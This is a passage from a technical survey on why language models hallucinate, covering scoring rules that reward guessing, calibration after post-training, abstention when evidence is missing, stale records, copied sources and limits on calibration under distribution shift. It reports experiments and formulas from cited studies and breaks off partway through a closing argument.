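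A model counts as calibrated here if its δ is small, which means that its output resembles the training text in one respect. This is separate from whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model declines every question it can't answer, its confidence may match its accuracy perfectly, but its δ may still be large because the model imitates the training text poorly. This is why Kalai and colleagues can write in the *Nature* version that well-behaved models should be poorly calibrated.

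The theorem's main limit is that it sets a high minimum rate of hallucination only for models that still imitate their training text, and the chatbots people use have gone through further training. Kalai and colleagues agree that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that had a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, lists the inevitability of hallucinations as a misconception. IBM Think quotes Kate Soule, a product manager at IBM, as saying that "there are always going to be hallucinations", but her claim is about products that have to answer open-ended questions, for which the database program would be of little use.

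Language models can also give wrong answers when the question contains all the evidence they need. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three every time. The model receives the word as a few tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as letters, which makes counting hard. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled out the word and counted one D.

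### Facts that appear only once

How often a model will meet a question like the one about the woman's birthday depends on how much the model has not seen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) estimates this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. A birdwatcher could use the same method to estimate how likely the next bird is to belong to a species she hasn't recorded. If 20 of the 100 birds in her notebook are the only ones of their species there, a good estimate is 20/100.

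The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors come from birthdays the model never saw, not necessarily from those that appear once, which it can memorise. The number of singletons only indicates how many unseen birthdays to expect.

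The exact result contains corrections that the 20% example leaves out. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays it is 364. Take a singleton rate of 0.2 and a δ of zero. With 10,000 training examples, the term containing N is 0.90, and the formula gives no useful minimum. With 100 million examples, that term shrinks to 0.015 and the minimum error rate is 0.18. The paper also proves that a calibrated algorithm exists whose error rate in the same case is at most about 0.20, so nobody can raise the minimum much. Kalai and Vempala had reached a similar conclusion in their original setting with a program that memorises the facts it has seen and invents unseen ones at random, at a suitable rate. It is a useless language model, but it is calibrated and its error rate stays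 close to the share of missing facts.

Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They used n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it and are simple enough for the researchers to control what appears in the data and how often. As the share of facts that appeared once went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the formula, which subtracts miscalibration from the minimum, because miscalibration also increased with the share of rare facts. The researchers also deliberately miscalibrated some models by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. The experiments support the theorem's account of how rare facts, calibration and errors are related, but an n-gram model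 is far simpler than a modern language model.

The minimum error rate depends on strong assumptions. According to *Innovation* (2026), the framework of Kalai and Vempala assumes that a model has no reliable signal for telling truth from falsehood outside the text it has seen. Birthdays nearly fit this assumption, because nothing about a person reveals the day. But a model can often infer a person's native language from their birthplace without having seen the language stated, so its error rate on such facts can be well below the share of them it has not seen.

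Kalai and colleagues also assume that users ask questions with the same frequencies as the training data. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it doesn't hold. That seems right for users who ask about obscure people, but users who mostly ask about Einstein should see fewer errors. A low singleton rate also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Books and articles usually appear many times in the training text, in catalogues, CVs and other people's references, yet language models are notorious for inventing citations. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do.

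### Scoring rules that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This post-training could teach a model to decline when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to judge the result favour guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than declining.

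The researchers examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. But its instructions suggest that an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

Results on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much the scoring rule can matter. In Kalai and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. It ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the team told both models to make their best guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. Only about one in ten of GPT-5-mini's additional guesses was right, so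 declining had been the better choice on most of those questions.

The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which the examiner wants an answer. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

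p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. At p = 0.8 an answer earns 0.2 points on average, and at p = 0.6 it loses 0.6. A target of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 to a penalty of 9. With a target of zero the penalty disappears, and the rule becomes the usual one, under which every guess pays.

In February 2026, the team tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time, stating the rule in an equivalent form, as partial credit for declining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so a program that declined every question would have beaten them. The negative scores at a penalty of 3 mean that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right, even though the prompt had made clear that answering with less than 75% confidence would lose points. This is direct evidence of overconfidence,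 and it doesn't rely on the models' stated confidence.

The same experiment tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. The table shows the results with no scoring rule in the prompt. The shares of wrong and declined answers were calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point or so because of rounding.

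| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the check improved all four models' scores, raising GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

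These experiments show which methods a scoring rule favours, but not that the usual rule caused the hallucinations, because none of them compared the same model trained under two rules. The table also contains some evidence against a simple version of the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions without being told to, and GPT-5-mini declined almost two thirds, though both competed on the same leaderboards as the other models. Developers can evidently resist the incentive to guess, even though it is real.

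Human ratings add to the pressure from benchmarks. Post-training often relies on a reward model, a program that learns from human ratings which replies people like. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. Changing the benchmarks would not remove it. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because guessing is still rewarded when the search finds nothing.

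Kalai and colleagues concede that users seldom state a threshold when they ask a question, so good results with a stated penalty may not carry over to ordinary use. A high penalty can also make a model too cautious, and Soule points out that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything is not very useful. Developers could also change pretraining so that it penalizes "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction. Santosh Vempala, one of the paper's authors, told IBM Think that this might reduce overall performance, since researchers don't fully understand why the present method works so well.

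### Confidence after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which includes reliability diagrams for the probabilities the model gave to options A to D in multiple-choice questions. The expected calibration error was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 afterwards. Kalai and colleagues reprint the plots and suggest that models lose calibration when reinforcement learning replaces the original training objective.

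Reinforcement learning can make a model badly overconfident while making it only slightly more accurate. Suppose that in questions of a certain kind, option A is right 60% of the time and option B 40%, and the model can't tell which questions are which. The model minimizes its pretraining loss by giving A a probability of 0.6. If reinforcement learning then gives one point for each right answer, a model that picks A with a probability of 0.6 earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while one that always picks A earns 0.6. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

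This applies to the probabilities of answers. Developers can separately train the confidence a model states in words, and the results differ between companies. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident and Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated. Both are recent, post-trained models, so post-training doesn't always lead to overconfidence.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed its results, every reported accuracy was below 30%, and most models had a calibration error above 70%. Those results come from an earlier generation of models. Kalai and colleagues also warn against treating calibration error as a measure of hallucination, because a model that always gives a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% hallucinates constantly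 but has a calibration error of zero.

Post-training can also teach a model to decline. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how this works inside Claude 3.5 Haiku by studying its features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features promotes replies saying that the model can't answer, and it is active by default when a user asks a question. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress the first group. Michael Jordan's name activates them, so the model answers "basketball" when asked about his sport. The model doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin, so the first group stays active and the model declines. When the researchers switched on the familiarity features, the model replied that Batkin played chess.

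The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known computer scientist, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. Familiarity with the name apparently suppressed the default refusal, though the model knew too little about his publications to answer. The finding explains some hallucinations in one model and may not apply to newer models. The researchers also studied a simplified copy of the model, and found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

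Developers ask for more restraint in their published instructions than these results show. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, as Kalai and colleagues summarise it. The ranking is vague, as they note, because it fits any penalty above zero for a wrong answer. A model that answers whenever it is 1% sure and one that answers only when it is 99% sure could both comply. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where it matters, and to express neither more nor less confidence than they have. This requires calibration but doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it answers.

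### When a needed fact is missing

Often the evidence is missing from the question or the documents that come with it, rather than from what the model learned in training. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) collected such questions from 20 datasets in AbstentionBench. Some leave out a necessary detail, some rest on a false premise, and some have no known answer. They tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at declining to answer. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at declining, by 24% on average.

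The results of AbstentionBench and the earlier SimpleQA seem to conflict, but the two tests measure different abilities. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and suggests that reasoning may help a model detect gaps in its knowledge. Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so the model only has to detect that it can't recall it, whereas in AbstentionBench it often has to detect that the question has no answer as written. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems that have solutions, which may teach them to produce a solution to every problem.

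Joren and colleagues (2025) studied systems that look up documents before they answer. They sorted cases by whether the documents contained enough information to settle the question, a condition they call sufficient context. When the context was insufficient, even strong models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. But models also often answered correctly in these cases, for instance because they had learned the missing fact in training, so a rule that made them decline whenever the context was insufficient would prevent many correct answers.

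*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) defines the sufficiency of evidence by p\*(x), the probability that a particular model answers correctly from evidence state x. The same state can therefore be sufficient for one model and insufficient for another. The model estimates its confidence, c(x), before it answers, because that is when it has to choose between answering and looking for more evidence.

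Evidence-state calibration has two criteria. The first is ordinary calibration: among all states with a confidence of c, the average probability of success is c. The second is evidence sensitivity. For any two states s and t of the same question,

c(t) − c(s) ≈ p\*(t) − p\*(s),

so if a new document raises the chance of a right answer by 0.3, confidence should rise by 0.3 as well.

The first criterion isn't enough. Suppose a model has to diagnose a patient who has been tired for two months. It is right 20% of the time from symptoms alone and 80% of the time with blood tests, but its confidence is 0.5 in both states. The average success rate across the two states is (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5, so the model is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is the same with or without the blood tests. If a hospital lets the model answer whenever its confidence is at least 0.4, it will diagnose from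 symptoms alone and be wrong four times out of five in those cases. If the hospital sets the limit at 0.6, the model will never answer, even when it has the test results.

Li and colleagues prove that the average squared error of a confidence splits into two parts:

E[(c − p\*)²] = E_i[(c̄_i − p̄_i)²] + E_i[ (1/(2m_i²)) Σ_{s,t} δ_st² ].

The index i runs over questions, each weighted by its number of states, m_i. Bars denote averages over the states of one question. The term δ_st is the change in confidence from state s to state t minus the change in the probability of success, and is unrelated to the δ in the hallucination theorems. The first part measures whether confidence is right on average for each question, and the second measures whether it follows the evidence.

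For the tired patient, average confidence and average success are both 0.5, so the first part is zero. Confidence doesn't change between the states while success changes by 0.6, so δ_st is −0.6 in one direction and 0.6 in the other. The second part is (0.36 + 0.36)/(2 × 4) = 0.09. Computing the squared error directly gives the same result, since confidence is off by 0.3 in each state and 0.3² = 0.09. If confidence were 0.3 and 0.9, it would change by the same 0.6 as success but be 0.1 too high in each state. The first part would then be 0.01 and the second zero.

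The researchers built several evidence states for each question in three datasets. MIMIC contains real emergency admissions with one of four abdominal diseases. The model always sees the patient's history, plus a selection of the physical examination, imaging and other tests. MedQA contains cases from the United States medical licensing examination. MuSiQue contains questions that take three facts to answer, each from a different Wikipedia paragraph. The researchers padded incomplete states there with related but useless paragraphs so that the model couldn't judge the evidence by its length.

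SuffiCE is a method that trains a language model to judge whether to answer now or seek more information. For each question and set of evidence, it samples ten answers from the model and records the share that are right. It takes the probability the model gives to "answer" as the model's confidence, and trains the model until this probability matches the recorded share. The training needs questions with known answers, but in use the model sees only the question and the evidence.

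For Kimi K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, SuffiCE lowered the Brier score on MIMIC from 0.219 to 0.105 and raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.844. (The Brier score here compares confidence with the success rate over ten answers, so it isn't comparable with scores for single answers.) Platt scaling, a simple recalibration, lowered the Brier score to 0.124 on its own, which is more than 80% of that improvement. It left the AUROC at 0.686 because rescaling that preserves the order of the confidence scores can't change the AUROC. The higher AUROC came from training on the evidence itself. SuffiCE also had the best scores in the other combinations of four models and three datasets, with Brier scores 5% to 28% below those of Platt scaling.

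Some MuSiQue questions form a chain, in which each fact is needed to look up the next. Before training, the model's confidence on these questions rose with every relevant paragraph. When the model had the first two paragraphs but not the last, its confidence was 0.71, although its success rate was only 0.06. After training, its confidence with the same two paragraphs was 0.16, and it rose only when the last paragraph was added. Claude 3.5 Haiku responded similarly to Karpathy's name. In both cases, familiar or relevant material made the model readier to answer without supplying the fact it needed.

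In one MedQA case, a two-day-old boy has Hirschsprung disease, a condition in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, named the disease in two of ten attempts from the history alone, in four with an X-ray added, and in all ten with a biopsy as well. Before training, its confidence at these three stages was 0.96, 0.99 and 1.00. After training, it was 0.50, 0.51 and 0.97. The trained model's confidence rose sharply with the decisive biopsy, but it was still 0.3 too high from the history alone and hardly changed when the X-ray doubled the success rate.

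The correlation between confidence and evidence across a whole dataset shows how well confidence follows changes in evidence. For Kimi K2.6, training raised this correlation from 0.43 to 0.63 on MuSiQue, but only from 0.32 to 0.47 on MIMIC. Training Qwen3.5-9B on complete evidence alone gave worse results on every measure. A model trained this way learns which questions are hard, but its training includes no examples with missing facts.

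One model can learn to predict how often another will succeed. The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B to predict Kimi K2.6's success rates without showing it any of Kimi's answers, and Qwen's Brier scores were as good as or better than those of Kimi's own trained estimates. A company could therefore use a separate, smaller model to decide when its main model has enough evidence, although the smallest one in the experiment, with 4 billion parameters, did clearly worse.

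The test sets were small, with 60 patients from MIMIC, 63 MedQA cases and 80 MuSiQue questions. The states of one patient are not independent evidence, and ten answers per state give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The researchers assembled the evidence in advance, whereas a doctor or a chatbot gathers it step by step and may choose the wrong test or ask the wrong question. They have not tried SuffiCE in a clinic, and they warn that its confidence should not replace clinical judgement.

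## What happens to confidence as data age

Evidence can weaken even when nothing in a file changes. Suppose a clerk enters a customer's correct address in 2019 and the customer moves in 2022. The record is now stale, meaning it was right when entered but is wrong today. Comparing the database with the customer's original form would reveal an address that was mistyped from the start, but not a stale one, because the form shows the same old address.

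Staleness can be defined exactly by treating a fact as a function of time, as *The Geometry of Forgetting* does (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026). Let a(t) be the true answer at time t, and let r be a record from time s. The record is an error if r ≠ a(s). It is stale at a later time t if r = a(s) but r ≠ a(t). An old record isn't necessarily stale. For example, a customer's old address is still right if the customer hasn't moved. A record's age only helps to estimate the probability that it is still right, which *Dynamic networks for currency estimation* (Sonck, Bronselaer and De Tré, 2025) calls its currency.

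A system's inputs, fitted model or calibration set can be out of date. A program that predicts a patient's risk of dying after surgery may read a blood pressure from a visit three years ago. Its weights may come from data on patients treated with older surgical methods. Or the hospital may have refitted the weights last month but kept an old Platt scaling, which converts scores into the death rates of an earlier decade. Measuring the patient's blood pressure again fixes only the first problem. A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data end.

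Most systems compute confidence from the content of a record, without accounting for how long ago the observation was made. An image classifier gives the same output for a photograph taken yesterday and an identical one taken seven years ago. Adding the date to the input would not be enough to fix this, because training sets usually pair each photograph with what was there when it was taken. The classifier therefore learns what a picture shows, while its users often want to know what is there now. To learn the effect of age, it would need old photographs paired with what is there today.

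Some systems do take age into account. *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (2018) describes scoring the technical traces of cyberattacks, such as suspicious internet addresses, and lowering the scores as the traces get older.

### A simple decay model

Suppose a record has a probability p₀ of being right when someone makes it, and right records become wrong at a constant rate λ. The probability that the record is right after a time t is then

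P(t) = p₀ · exp(−λt).

With p₀ = 0.98, a rate of 5% a year and an age of seven years, this gives 0.98 × 0.705 = 0.69. A system that ignores age still shows 98%. Someone who used 1,000 such records would expect 20 to be wrong, but about 310 would be. A user who needed at least 90% certainty should have stopped relying on the record after about 20 months. (Seven years is also the age of the imagery in the Minab strike, one of the cases examined later.)

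The formula assumes that a wrong record never becomes right again, so P(t) approaches zero. That is reasonable for an address, but not for a yes-or-no fact that can change back. If a shop switches between opening and closing on Sundays at a rate of 5% a year in either direction, the probability that the record is right after seven years is 0.5 + 0.48 × exp(−0.7) = 0.74. This probability approaches 0.5 as the record ages, so a very old record of this kind is uninformative, but it isn't evidence for the opposite.

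*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, includes exp(−λt) as a measure of currency. The measure needs a date for every record and a suitable rate, λ, for every kind of attribute. *A Survey of Data Quality Measurement and Monitoring Tools* (2019) defines the rate as the average number of values that become outdated in a given period. A company could estimate it by rechecking a random sample. If 38 of 400 addresses have changed after two years, λ = −ln(362/400)/2, or about 0.05 a year. Counting only the customers who reported a move would underestimate the rate.

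When nobody can recheck the records, the rate has to come from judgement. Heinrich and Hristova (2014), in *A Fuzzy Metric for Currency*, give a method for turning experts' estimates into a measure of currency. *Personalization of Dataset Retrieval Results using a Metadata-based Data Valuation Method* (2024) applies a rate of 20% to every dataset. The choice matters because after seven years a rate of 20% leaves a factor of 0.25, while a rate of 5% leaves 0.70.

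A single rate fits badly when some records change much more often than others. Suppose 90% of a company's records are birth dates, which never change, and 10% are the phone numbers of temporary staff, which change at a rate of 50% a year. The average rate is 5%, so the formula gives every record a 0.69 probability of being correct after seven years. By then, 98% of the birth dates are still right, but only 3% of the phone numbers are. The correction has made the system underconfident about the birth dates and left it badly overconfident about the phone numbers.

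*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests on synthetic data, Wikipedia's revision history and simulated patient records. Applying one decay rate to everything performed 18 times worse than ignoring age altogether. Precision improved when the system learned separate rates based on how long values had lasted. In almost every group, values that had already lasted a long time were less likely to change soon. The exception was chemotherapy regimens, which normally end on a schedule.

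Changes can also cluster in time. A mayor with a four-year term is unlikely to be replaced before the next election, so the rate of change is close to zero for years and then jumps. If a town renumbers a street, every address on it becomes stale on the same day. For 100 addresses on the street at 69% confidence, the formula predicts about 31 wrong ones, but the true number could be zero or 100. *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2022) found that an exponential curve fitted the overall decline in the usefulness of old Reddit posts better than the alternatives. However, the rate of decline differed by topic, and the hockey forum had regular swings around the curve.

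### Old models and old calibration sets

A model can keep its discrimination for years while its calibration deteriorates. Suppose better treatment halves every patient's odds of dying. True risks of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 fall to 0.67, 0.33 and 0.11. The old model still ranks the patients correctly, but all its predictions are too high. Hospitals that monitor only the AUROC will therefore miss the problem.

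One early example is EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of death soon after heart surgery. According to *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, its calibration drifted as the patient population changed. The same paper warns that using a model can make it out of date, because doctors who act on its predictions change the relationship between symptoms and outcomes.

More recent studies have followed models for eight years. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applied a 2016 model of severe tooth loss to later rounds of an American health survey. By 2024 its AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but its expected calibration error had risen from 0.007 to 0.035. The number of cases almost exactly matched the prediction in 2016, but by 2024 there were 79 cases for every 100 predicted.

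Drift doesn't necessarily grow with age. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* tested a score from 2015 on four later surveys, and its AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860. For every 100 suicide attempts the score predicted, there were about 83 in 2017, 92 in 2019, 102 in 2021 and 90 in 2023. The error was largest in 2017, the earliest of the four surveys, so a smooth decay curve would have described this model poorly.

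*Validation is not enough* studied clinical AI systems after deployment and found that calibration deteriorated earlier and more than discrimination. The deterioration was more strongly associated with missing and delayed inputs than with changes in the patients. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that hospitals should monitor their data feeds as well as their patient populations.

Discrimination can decline too. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty* tested a model for cancer patients on a later group from the same hospital. The model's AUROC was 0.663, compared with 0.724 in patients from the original period. It mainly underestimated risk among those at low to moderate risk, so ageing doesn't always make predictions too high.

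How to correct an outdated model depends on what has changed. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* distinguishes level drift, in which only the overall risk changes, from structural drift, in which the proper weights of the variables change. Re-estimating the baseline risk corrects level drift, but structural drift requires refitting the model. In the study's records of Polish intensive care patients from 2010 to 2020, 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed between the earlier and later years. The model as a whole still showed only level drift, because some of the changes offset one another.

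Either repair needs recent outcomes. Recalibrating today's model on patients from 2016 would match its predictions to 2016 death rates. For slow outcomes, recent data may not exist. A hospital that predicts five-year survival has complete results only for patients it treated at least five years ago.

### Language models and their knowledge cutoffs

A language model's stated cutoff is a poor guide to the extent of its knowledge, which can end much earlier. It may also extend a few months past the stated date, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). *LLMLagBench* (2025) found signs of several partial cutoffs within individual models, perhaps from different stages of training.

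Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compared what models know with what they claim to know, using questions about 2,226 dated facts such as American inflation, share prices and interest rates. One version of each question asked only for the value, and another also required the model to choose between "I know this value" and "I do not know this value". Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance on facts dated after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. It kept choosing "I know this value" for facts dated as late as early 2023, up to seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

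GPT-5 had the opposite problem. It answered 76% of the questions correctly, where guessing would get about 27%, but reported knowing only 38% of the values. Even when it reported not knowing a value, it was right 61% of the time. The values tested, such as the inflation rate for June 2023, don't change over time, so the experiment shows how poorly some models' reports of what they know match their accuracy, but not how they handle a fact that has since changed.

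Models seem to detect their training cutoffs to some extent. In *TiEBe* (2025), a test on notable world events, most models were less accurate and declined to answer more often on events from 2023 to 2025, around or after their cutoffs.

Elbadry and colleagues tested six small open models on facts that had changed, such as who coaches a football team or heads a government. When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama-2 named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach. The researchers separated stale answers like this one from invented names. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for stale answers and 2.93 for invented ones.

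Uncertainty was higher on average for stale answers, but not reliably enough to filter them out. Flagging answers above the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the stale ones, and 31% of stale answers had higher confidence than the median correct answer. For questions about years after the cutoff, the usual confidence signals barely distinguished changed from unchanged facts, with average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57.

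A simple classifier that the researchers trained on the models' internal activity did much better, with AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.95. It can't detect an event that is missing from the model's training data, so it presumably picks up signs that an answer lies near the limit of the model's knowledge. The same questions nearly always got higher scores in models whose cutoffs came before the change than in those whose cutoffs came after it, which supports this explanation. All six models had cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, and the researchers chose kinds of facts that change often, so the percentages may not apply to current models or to ordinary questions.

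There is less evidence about the confidence that models state in words. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), for example, excludes claims whose truth changes over time. Models can also fail after a cutoff for reasons other than old knowledge. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether particular scientific advances would happen and found them substantially overconfident. GPT-5.4 was correct about half the time both before and after its cutoff, so its poor results had little to do with the age of its training data.

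### Whether dates and search repair the problem

Telling a model today's date changes some of its behaviour. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) put a year in the prompt and tested in two ways which year the model treated as current. When they asked directly, the model's answer matched the prompt 94.6% of the time. They also had the model continue phrases such as "In 2024 there", where "was" implies that the year is in the past and "will" implies that it is in the future. The year implied by the verb matched the prompt only 1.7% of the time.

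Qian and colleagues found a similar split when they told GPT-5 to answer as if the date were earlier. The rate at which it claimed to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. In both experiments, the date affected what the model said about time more than the knowledge behind its answers.

Web search can return outdated pages as well as newer facts. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, in which official guidance had replaced one correct answer with another. It tested models on questions they had answered correctly on their own, this time giving them an outdated document. With no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt told them to prefer the document over prior knowledge,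 the rates rose to 66% and 75%, though these partly measure how well the models follow instructions. In a separate test of GPT-5.5, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so search works well when it finds current evidence.

Another experiment tested whether models could work out from dates that a document no longer applied. Each model saw the same document twice, once with a question date before the guidance changed and once with a date after. The dates alone had little effect. When the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47. Large models can use an expiry date, but someone has to know and record it. An organisation that knows its guidance has lapsed could instead remove the document.

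Ranking newer documents higher reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

### Copies of an old record

Suppose a laboratory tested a village well seven years ago and recorded it as clean with 98% certainty, and three map services later copied the entry. As with the copied shop directories, a program that treats the four records as independent is far too confident. Starting from even odds, it calculates odds of about 5.8 million to one that the well is clean. If clean wells become contaminated at a rate of 5% a year, the correct probability is 69%.

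*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a standard formula for how many independent sources a set of related sources is worth. If the sources' errors are normally distributed with equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ, k sources are worth k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Four sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent sources, and four exact copies, which have a correlation of 1, are worth one.

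Copying can also hide the age of a record. If one of the map services imported the entry last month and stored the import date, the decay formula will return almost 98%. The formula has to count the age from the date of the laboratory's test, which may not have been copied.

Even if four laboratories had independently found the well clean seven years ago, the probability that it is clean today would be at most 70%, although their agreement would raise p₀ almost to 1. The single old record alone gives a probability of 69%, and one new clean result from a test that is right 90% of the time would raise that to about 95%.

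Language models can treat copies of a report as independent confirmation. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed models false news reports about invented people. With one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the false claims and phi4 accepted 21%. With three identical reports, each from a different outlet, they accepted 71% and 90%. With ten, they accepted 44% and 50%, so the models were not simply counting reports. A note that all the reports came from one wire story made no significant difference to either model.

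Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, accepted 64% of the claims after one report and 76% after three copies, which was not a statistically significant difference. It accepted none with the note, but all of them when the three reports were worded differently and had no note. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that most models heavily discount exact repetitions. Reworded copies may therefore be more likely than exact ones to mislead stronger models.

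Asking several models to check the record may add little. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes an experiment by Kohli in which nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Together, they provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

Telling a model to count each source once can make it discard useful evidence. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and calculated the probability a perfect reasoner would give. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, but when reports from the same source had independent errors, following it moved their answers further from the correct probability. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction in that case, but did better with it when the reports were exact copies.

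A system could instead remove copies before giving the reports to the model. Metales and colleagues tried this on about 15,000 real articles into which they had inserted claims. Giving phi4 only one report from each group of copies cut its acceptance of false claims from at least 57% to 9%, and lowered its acceptance of true ones by 2.4 percentage points. Reworded copies are harder to find. A detector based on text similarity found 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 200 articles rewritten by a language model.

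## What theory guarantees when the data change

Suppose a hospital trained and calibrated a system on scans of its own patients, and now uses it to read scans from a new clinic. The hospital has diagnoses for the old patients but not yet for the new ones. No method can guarantee that the system's confidence is right for the new patients without an assumption about how they differ from the old ones.

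### Two worlds with the same data

Imagine that every scan from the new clinic shows a shadow on the lung, and that 80% of the hospital's old patients with such a shadow had a certain disease. In world A, 80% of the clinic's patients have the disease too. In world B only 20% do, because a harmless local dust causes most of the shadows. The argument then has four steps:

1. The old scans, the old diagnoses and the new scans are the same in both worlds. Only the new diagnoses differ, and the hospital doesn't have them.
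2. A method can use only the data it receives, so its output is the same in both worlds. (If it uses random numbers, each output is equally likely in both.)
3. A calibrated confidence that a patient has the disease is 0.8 in world A and 0.2 in world B.
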